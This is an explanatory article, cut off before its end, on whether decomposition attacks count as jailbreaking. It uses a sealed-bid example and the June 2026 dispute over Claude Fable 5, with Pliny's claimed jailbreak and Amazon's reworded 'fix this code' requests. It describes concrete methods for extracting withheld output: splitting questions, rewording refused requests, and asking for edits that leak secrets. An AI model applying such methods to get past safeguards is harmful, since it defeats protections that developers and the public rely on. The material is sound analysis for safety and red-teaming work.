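# Whether attacks made of individually harmless steps count as jailbreaking a language model

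## Jailbreaks, safeguards and tasks split into harmless steps

A jailbreak, in the loose sense that all sides share, is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. A language model is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes a written prompt and produces a reply. Its safeguards are whatever its developer has set up to stop people from using it for harm. Most jailbreaks are easy to recognize. Someone disguises a request that the model would normally refuse, for example as role-play, and the model answers it.

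Decomposition attacks are harder to classify. The attacker splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, gives them to the model separately, and combines the results outside it. The model answers only questions it is allowed to answer. Some writers call this a jailbreak, some call it a different kind of attack, and some see no failure of the safeguards. Calling something a jailbreak can have consequences. After US officials learned of a disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they put export controls on the model and Anthropic took it offline until July 1, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

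### How developers guard a model

Developers layer several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, found that ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, saying that this is illegal. When deciding whether to refuse, a model has only the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer or from a deployer, meaning a business that offers the model inside its own product. It has no access to other conversations unless the product has a memory feature that copies old chats in, and it cannot check whether a user who claims to be a locksmith is one.

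Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read a model's incoming requests, its replies or both, and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic trained its first generation of classifiers on artificial examples, which it generated from written rules about what the model should and should not help with. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper, the output classifier scores a reply while the model is still producing it and can stop it partway through.

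Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, so the developer has to choose which error to prefer. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these requests the "safety margin". Adjusting the threshold for blocking cannot solve the problem of dual use, where the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate and harmful ends, as in much of computer security. Professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a classifier cannot verify either from the text alone.

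Monitoring covers a longer stretch of behavior. OpenAI told Metz in 2023 that it would warn or suspend a user who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them. Anthropic likewise analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact. Monitoring can connect requests made on different days, but often only after the model has answered them, and only within one company's records. Judging a request together with earlier ones from the same conversation, account or group of accounts is called stateful monitoring. A classifier that reads a whole conversation instead of the latest message already does a little of this. Finally, developers can control who gets access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

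Academic work on jailbreaks has concentrated on the safeguards closest to the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, sorts the defenses into five types by where they act: filters on the incoming prompt, safety instructions placed before the conversation, retraining of the model, interventions while the model is generating text, and filters on the finished reply. All five act between a prompt and its reply, and the scheme has no place for account monitoring. That omission makes much less sense if a jailbreak can be spread over twenty replies than if it happens in one.

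### Where the word came from, and what it leaves out

"Jailbreak" may go back to Unix, where a "jail" confines a program to one part of the file system. Its modern sense comes from the iPhone, whose owners began removing Apple's restrictions in 2007 to install software that Apple had not approved. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds no single event that marks the word's move to AI, but people applied it to ChatGPT from the start. A post titled *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that users had found by the end of the first day, in November 2022. A few months later, a student named Alex Albert was running a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them. Jenna Burrell, a researcher whom Metz interviewed, placed these hobbyists in a tradition going back to the 1950s, when people used recorded tones to trick the telephone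 network into giving them free calls.

In this older usage, a jailbreak did not have to be harmful. An iPhone owner who broke Apple's lock to install a harmless game had still jailbroken the phone. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing. But jailbreaking a phone changes the phone so that the owner can run what they like afterwards, while a jailbreak prompt does not change the model, and the next conversation starts with every safeguard in place.

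People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an application will feed to a model. Riedl also tried prompt injection, putting false details about himself on his web page in white letters on a white background. Within a day or two, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was repeating one of them. He had slipped text into material that the chatbot treated as information, rather than talking it out of a refusal. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. For him, an attack counts as prompt injection only if it mixes untrusted text with a trusted prompt that an application's developer wrote. Jailbreaking means subverting the safety filters built into the model itself. Taken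 literally, this definition of jailbreaking would exclude tricking a separate classifier, which developers now also count as a jailbreak.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved its definitions closer to Willison's. In January 2024 he objected that the agency had classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but its later glossary treats the two as separate (NIST, 2025). The glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker reaches the model through an outside resource they control, such as a web page, and the victim is often the user.

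Ordinary misuse doesn't require circumventing a safeguard. If someone asks a model for a courteous business letter and then uses it to defraud a pensioner, the model has helped with a crime, but no safeguard forbade courteous letters. NIST uses a separate term, "misuse enablement", for circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed on its use. A decomposition attack doesn't fit neatly into either category, because each question resembles the request for the letter, but the person asking wants exactly what the restrictions are meant to withhold.

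### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The standard example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any question. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. Anthropic adds a lower grade, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request through the safety margin but doesn't reach anything the company regards as really dangerous.

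How a test is graded can decide whether it counts as a success. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its prototype classifiers, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. According to the account Willison quotes, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. A technique that unlocked nine of the ten would not have changed that result. Willison was disappointed by this target because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

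Later results were mixed. CNAS reports that Anthropic's improved defenses withstood universal jailbreaks for more than 1,700 hours of testing, although testers found narrower ones. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Both CNAS and Anthropic describe a universal jailbreak as wording that gets past a model's safeguards. A decomposition attack made of ordinary questions contains no such wording, so it is not obvious where it belongs on the scale from narrow to universal.

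### Eight sealed bids

For example, a town receives eight sealed bids for a building contract and uses a language model to answer inquiries. The model has the result. Until the town announces it, the model may answer yes-or-no questions about the winner but may not say which bidder won. It also refuses questions like "Was it bidder 6?", because a "yes" would reveal the winner. A user asks three permitted questions.

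| Question | Answer | Bidders that fit this answer alone | Bidders that fit all answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the winner one of bidders 1 to 4? | No | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Is the winner bidder 1, 2, 5 or 6? | Yes | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Does the winner have an odd number? | No | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 |

Bidder 6 won. Each answer halves the field, from eight to four to two to one. With *n* yes-or-no answers, a user can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so three well-chosen questions are the fewest that guarantee finding the winner among eight bidders.

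Anyone who reads only one of the three replies still has four bidders to choose from. None of the questions depends on the answer to another, so the user could ask them in any order, in separate conversations or from three different accounts, and work out the secret by hand. The answers in this example are easy to combine and together give the exact secret, but with a difficult technical task the permitted answers may leave gaps, and filling them may take expertise that the attacker lacks.

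### Which cases are in dispute

Writers use "splitting" and "multi-step" for several different things, and most of the confusion clears up once one asks where the pieces come together.

Sometimes the model itself combines the harmless steps. In payload splitting, which Chen and colleagues include in their survey of jailbreaks, an attacker breaks a forbidden request into fragments that no filter flags, then has the model rejoin them and respond to the whole. In the town's case, the user would collect the three answers and then get the model to work out which bidder fits them all. The model would reply "bidder 6", which it is not allowed to say. In escalation, one of the seven types of jailbreak that Xu and colleagues list, the attacker builds up context over many turns to steer the model toward content it would have refused at the start. A user might chat about the tender, then about the strengths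 of the various firms, until the model names the bidder. Nearly everyone calls these cases jailbreaks, however innocent the early messages were, because they end in a forbidden output, a single reply that breaks the developer's policy when read on its own. The same goes for a mixed case in which most steps are harmless but the attacker has to trick the model into one of them.

In the other cases, no such reply appears. In the simplest, shown in the table, the user assembles the answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated this by having one model write the innocent-looking questions and combine another model's answers. They class this procedure as something other than a jailbreak. The user may also spread the work over several models. If three companies' models all had the bids, each could answer one question, and no company would hold more than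 a third of the exchange.

The steps may also be actions instead of answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. An agent in the town's office might receive seven separate filing jobs, each of which moves one losing bid to the archive. Each job is routine, but together they reveal the winner without the agent ever naming it, because only the winning bid is left in the folder.

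Writers on the subject disagree only about these cases, in which no single reply or action breaks a rule, and they disagree over which of three tests should decide them. Under the output test, a jailbreak has to produce at least one forbidden output, so the three answers about the bids are not a jailbreak. Under the intent test, the same three questions are a jailbreak if the user asks them in order to learn what the model is supposed to withhold, and an ordinary inquiry if not. Under the result test, a series of steps is a jailbreak if the whole task, once someone has put the pieces together, gives the user the harmful help the safeguards were meant to prevent.

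## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, two parties reported jailbreaking it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker, said he had beaten the model's safeguards with a team of AI agents. Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, and with further work by hand they got useful results. Anthropic said that Pliny's post showed no jailbreak and that Amazon's finding was a narrow one. The US government thought Amazon's finding serious enough to force the model off the market for almost three weeks. Much of the argument that followed was about whether getting past a safeguard is enough to count as a jailbreak, or whether the attacker must also obtain something dangerous. Decomposition attacks raise the same question.

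### Release, shutdown and return

Fable 5 was developed from Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and chain several into a complete attack on its own. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 American technology and finance companies in April, and later to about 40 more, so they could repair their systems before criminals found the same flaws. Anthropic called this program Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5, the version for everyone else, on June 9. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about computer security or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

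Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on a call with the White House about another matter, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

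The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive gave no specific details of the concern either.

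The directive required a license before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m. The shutdown seems to have been the intention. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company could no longer have the model out.

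Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Rep. Liccardo's office, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), called the order a "significant new application" of those powers.

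Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier against Amazon's method. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies, and opened a program for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

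### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Pliny, already known for jailbreaking other models, announced on X soon after the release that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he credited a method that had several AI agents work on the prompts. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

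SecurityWeek does not mention harmless sub-questions, but *Claude Fable 5 jailbreak*, on the little-known site Botcrawl, lists them as part of the attack, along with altered text, long preparatory context and a model that helped reassemble the pieces. So the attack probably used decomposition, though the evidence is thin and it is unclear how much this contributed. It is also unclear which model did the reassembling. If Fable 5 did, the case belongs with payload splitting, which nearly everyone calls a jailbreak. If another model did, Fable 5 may have answered only questions that looked harmless.

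Anthropic said this was not a jailbreak. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the company's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which works on almost all language models. The classifiers run separately, so persuading the model does not switch them off. Anthropic also examined the answers he had posted and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It then checked recent use more widely and found no one getting truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

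The point about other models is plausible, because Botcrawl describes screenshots in which the system appeared to switch away from Fable 5 after detecting a sensitive topic, as Anthropic had designed it to do. Outsiders can't verify the rest of the company's account. Even if Anthropic is right about every answer, its conclusion depends on a demanding definition of jailbreaking. Refusal training is a safeguard too, and NIST's glossary requires only that the user intend to circumvent restrictions on the model's outputs, as Pliny plainly did. The security expert Bruce Schneier didn't require dangerous results either. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", and several of his commenters took him to mean Pliny.

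### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon did not publish its report, but Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, have described its contents. Moussouris received a copy from Anthropic and wrote about it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and the models did. The researchers turned the output into scripts that test the fixes, through what Moussouris calls "a multistep and manual process".

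In its own summary, Anthropic described the results in less innocent terms, saying the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two accounts probably describe the same material, because a test of whether a repair blocks an attack can also show that the attack works on an unrepaired program. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said this kind of "proof of concept" seemed to be what alarmed the White House. He explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that it can give an intruder a blueprint, but that security teams also use it to work out how to protect their systems.

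A model can't repair a flaw without finding it first, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. Something similar could happen with the sealed bids. Suppose the town's model refuses to say who won, and a user gives it a draft letter congratulating bidder 4 and asks it to correct any mistakes. If the model changes the 4 to a 6, it has revealed the winner through an ordinary edit. But hardly anyone needs that letter corrected before the announcement, whereas programmers need their code fixed every day.

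Amazon's finding only partly resembles a decomposition attack. The model first refused, then complied when the researchers described much the same work differently, and rewording is a common way to jailbreak a model. But the reworded request was also an ordinary one, which disguised requests usually are not. The steps that followed look more like decomposition, since people did them by hand using output the model had provided. Even Anthropic, which has the full report, does not identify a reply that clearly broke its rules, and it calls the behavior "a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards".

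### Why officials saw a jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had been the administration's AI czar, explained the government's reasoning on X on June 13, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the guardrails keep the public from using Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way to bypass them. Sacks argued that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and they "reluctantly" imposed the controls.

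This reasoning also explains why the administration left other companies' models alone, even though those models could do the same things. An official told Axios that none of them passed the bar Mythos had set. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials also feared foreign adversaries could jailbreak Fable 5 if researchers in the United States could, and that a second researcher's claim had alarmed them too. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak, and thezvi cites later reporting in The Verge that traced the story to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

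The best version of the officials' case comes from an opponent, thezvi, who compares the situation to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The worry is that the bear got out. Similarly, Amazon's researchers found only flaws that weaker models could find, but the next user might attempt something more serious. He thinks the comparison fails because the model was doing its job and hadn't escaped. He also proposes a test to settle the matter, using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Someone would attack the software with Fable 5 and Amazon's method, without knowing in advance where the flaw is, and others would try with the weaker models. If the people using Fable 5 got further, the method would provide uplift, meaning that it lets attackers do more than they could with the tools they already have.

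Amazon's researchers used publicly known or planted flaws, so their work can't answer that question. The officials were right that a safeguard had failed, since Fable 5 did much of what it had refused to do when the request was described differently. No public evidence shows that Fable 5 gave anyone the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

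### Anthropic's answer and the safety margin

On June 12, Anthropic called Amazon's finding "a narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that it was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also expected that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. Outside testing supports at least the claim about narrow jailbreaks. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days.

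Anthropic did not expect to prevent every jailbreak, so it had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones through monitoring. To allow this monitoring, it had started keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it said had real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

After the controls were lifted, Anthropic explained the finding in terms of its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

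| How Anthropic regards the request | Example | What the classifiers should do | What it calls a jailbreak that gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Most everyday coding | Allow it | None needed |
| Probably benign (the safety margin) | Some routine debugging | Block it | Minor |
| Ambiguous | Finding security vulnerabilities | Block it | Sometimes still minor |
| Clearly harmful | Building a chain of exploits | Block it | Narrow or universal, depending on how much it unlocks |

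In the town's case, a safety margin would mean refusing any question that mentions a bidder by number, including "When did bidder 6 send in its paperwork?" Someone who rewords that question and gets an answer has bypassed a safeguard but learned nothing about who won. Anthropic calls this kind of breach minor. A wider margin will lead to more such breaches because it blocks more harmless requests.

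Just after Fable 5's launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Still, the Amazon finding doesn't fit the "minor" label as well as Anthropic suggests. The company says the method only gave access to "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its own explanation of the classifiers gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, one step beyond the safety margin. Anthropic accounts for this by saying that a minor jailbreak may sometimes extend to ambiguous behavior. The label therefore depends on a judgment about danger, and the officials had judged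 the danger differently.

Anthropic also changed its definition of a jailbreak. It had told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak gives meaningful help with something dangerous. By June 30 it was defining jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, which under the earlier definition would mean they weren't jailbreaks.

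### Moussouris and the security experts

Moussouris was unusually well placed to judge the Amazon report. She created the first programs through which Microsoft and the Pentagon paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and she spent years as a US expert renegotiating an international agreement whose export controls had accidentally covered defensive security work. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She told reporters that the finding "is not a jailbreak", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* includes the name she proposed for the method, "Defense Oriented Prompting".

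She argues that defenders need a model that will help them find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. The researchers' prompts worked, she says, because they were defensive requests. In her view, a developer can't remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs, and attackers would still have foreign models that US export controls do not reach. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a note on her post. He wrote that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

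Moussouris used the word "bypass" inconsistently. On her blog she wrote that this kind of help "is not a guardrail bypass". In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *Cybersecurity Vets Protest 'Dangerous' US Government Ban On Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, she said that the method in the paper "is a guardrail bypass technique", and that other models don't need one because they will often review code when simply asked. The two statements are compatible if she meant that the researchers got around a guardrail that was blocking legitimate work. In that case she and the officials agree about what happened and disagree about whether it matters. Her account of why the prompts worked is also incomplete, since an attacker could make the same request and the model could not distinguish the two.

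Stamos organized an open letter, sent on June 14, to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and 126 by the time SC Media published *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which the government should not treat as an offensive ability. They said that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same, so the order hurt defenders without improving safety. They asked instead for rules based on published research and a democratic process.

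The number of signatures is weak evidence about the Amazon report itself, because Moussouris's colleagues signed the letter without having read the report. Some specialists also found the letter's case too convenient. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security startup, said that its statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the export controls himself, criticized signatories who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down. The letter's comparison with other models was right, though, and Anthropic's tests later supported it.

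### Weaker models and the new classifier

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same ones as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model tested produced the same demonstration. There were at least eight of these models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic had said on June 12 that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

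These results are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what other people could do with the method. If every model passes a test, the test can't show which is strongest, and Fable 5 might have done better than the others on harder code. Anthropic went beyond its published comparison when it concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That conclusion is true of the cases in the report, and thezvi's experiment would test whether it also holds for code in which only Mythos can find the flaw.

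Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

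Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block it, but this weakened the model for defense, as she expected. The block may also have done little to hinder attackers, because the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for other ordinary requests that might produce the same result.

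### What stayed unpublished, and who stood to gain

The missing Amazon report is the largest gap in the public record. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work Fable 5 did and how much the researchers did by hand, which is the most important thing to know about an attack made of harmless steps. The government did not publish its evidence either. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only "verbal evidence", and the press had to obtain a copy of the directive. Nobody published what the other five companies told officials.

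Sources gave conflicting accounts of Amazon's role. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while a White House official told Wired that Amazon routinely tests software running on its systems. The Financial Times was told that Jassy had spoken to officials about AI models in general, not specifically about Anthropic. Amazon declined to comment.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a report that damaged the company would also hurt Amazon. That makes simple sabotage unlikely, but if officials had asked for the tests, Amazon also had a reason to show them a result. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and had labeled it a supply chain risk, after the company refused to give the Pentagon permission to use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop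 that the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the Mythos access list after officials approved an earlier version.

Anthropic had the most to lose because it was preparing to go public, at a recent valuation of $965 billion, and needed customers to believe that its safeguards worked. It also chose Moussouris as its outside reader. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on the report's contents. She and the letter's signatories also had a stake in the dispute, since many of them worked for companies that wanted the model back. Pliny's reputation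 depends on breaking new models quickly.

Given these interests, the most useful statements are those that went against the speaker's own. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that Amazon's researchers had found "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards", though by then it had settled with the government and had less reason to argue. Moussouris also called the method a bypass, while campaigning against the export controls. No comparable statement supports the claim that the method unlocked Mythos's dangerous abilities.

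## The view that a jailbreak needs a forbidden output

Most research on jailbreaks applies the output test, usually without arguing for it. A researcher takes a request that the model would refuse, rewrites it, sends it, and has a judge decide whether the reply breaks the rules. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. If the judge finds no violation, the attack counts as a failure.

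### The formula

Xu and colleagues write this definition in symbols. The table applies it to the town's model, which may answer yes-or-no questions about the winning bid but may not say who won. In this example, the attacker uses an ordinary disguise.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the town's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pₕ | A harmful request that the model would normally refuse | "Which bidder won?" |
| T | The change that the attacker makes to the request | Turning it into a piece of fiction |
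| Pⱼ = T(Pₕ) | The jailbreak prompt that results | A request for a scene in which the mayor announces the winner |
| Mₐ | The model, after safety training | The town's model |
| Rₜ = Mₐ(Pⱼ) | The model's reply to the jailbreak prompt | A scene in which the mayor names bidder 6 |
| Judge(Rₜ, Pₕ) | True if the reply fulfills the aim of the original request | True |

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(Rₜ, Pₕ) = true, where Rₜ is the model's reply and Pₕ is the attacker's original request. The judge isn't shown the rewritten prompt that the attacker sent, because the rewriting may have hidden what the attacker wanted. If that prompt asked for a scene, a judge that read only the prompt and the reply might conclude that the model had written a good scene.

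Papers on defenses sometimes use a simpler test. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CCFC*, describe a defense that reduces each prompt to its core request. They define a violation function V, which takes a reply and returns 1 if it contains content that breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has a prohibited instruction I and looks for a wrapper C to put around it, so that the model L is as likely as possible to produce a violation:

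maximize, over all C, the probability that V(L(C∘I)) = 1

V does not take the original request into account at all. It tests directly for a forbidden output.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that pass whichever test they chose. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 evaluated attacks by this rate alone. But rates from different papers are hard to compare. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sometimes could not reproduce published rates, partly because the field has no standard definition of success. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some require that the reply achieve what the attacker wanted.

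### What the judge gets to read

Suppose the user asks the three permitted questions instead. The harmful request is still "Which bidder won?", and the model would still refuse it, so the first part of the formula applies. But T turns one prompt into a single new prompt, and this user has written three. Whether this counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on how we extend the formula to cover several prompts.

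| What the judge reads | Can the judge tell who won? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One question and its reply | No, four bidders remain | No jailbreak |
| The three replies joined together: "No. Yes. No." | No, the answers are meaningless without the questions | No jailbreak |
| All three questions with their replies | Yes, only bidder 6 fits | Jailbreak |

The middle row matters because the judge in the survey's formula is not given the attacker's prompts. That makes sense for a disguised request, but in a decomposition attack the questions carry much of the information. If the model replied in full sentences, such as "The winner is not one of bidders 1 to 4", the joined replies would be enough to identify bidder 6. So the same attack could pass or fail the formula's test depending on how tersely the model replies.

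Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the judge reads. When they define the attack success rate, they give the judge the reply and the jailbreak prompt, Pⱼ, instead of the original request. This is probably a slip in notation, and it may make little difference for a disguised request. For the bids, it could change the verdict, because the judge would see a permitted question and a truthful answer and have no reason to flag the reply.

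The violation function V has a related problem, because its definition leaves open whether a text "contains" what a reader can deduce from it. A researcher could give V the whole exchange as one long text, but the exchange only implies that bidder 6 won, so it is unclear whether V should return 1.

The survey covers attacks that take many turns, so Xu and colleagues don't think a jailbreak has to fit into one prompt. The formula can be applied to escalation by treating the earlier conversation as part of the prompt and judging the last reply, where the forbidden output appears. None of the three answers about the bids is a forbidden output, and if they come from three accounts, there is no shared conversation to judge.

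MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, explicitly limits its benchmark to one prompt and one reply, with no memory of earlier interactions. The benchmark leaves out attacks over several turns and attacks on agents, though Maple and colleagues describe these as limits of the current release, not of the intended scope. Researchers built both the benchmark and the survey's formula around rewritten requests, so neither is a considered verdict on decomposition attacks.

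A researcher who combines the replies knows which ones belong together and what the attacker wanted, but a developer's safeguards may have neither piece of information. Once the judge reads the whole exchange and asks whether the attacker got what they wanted, the output test is nearly the same as the result test. Keeping the two tests separate requires judging each reply by itself.

### Reasons to judge each reply by itself

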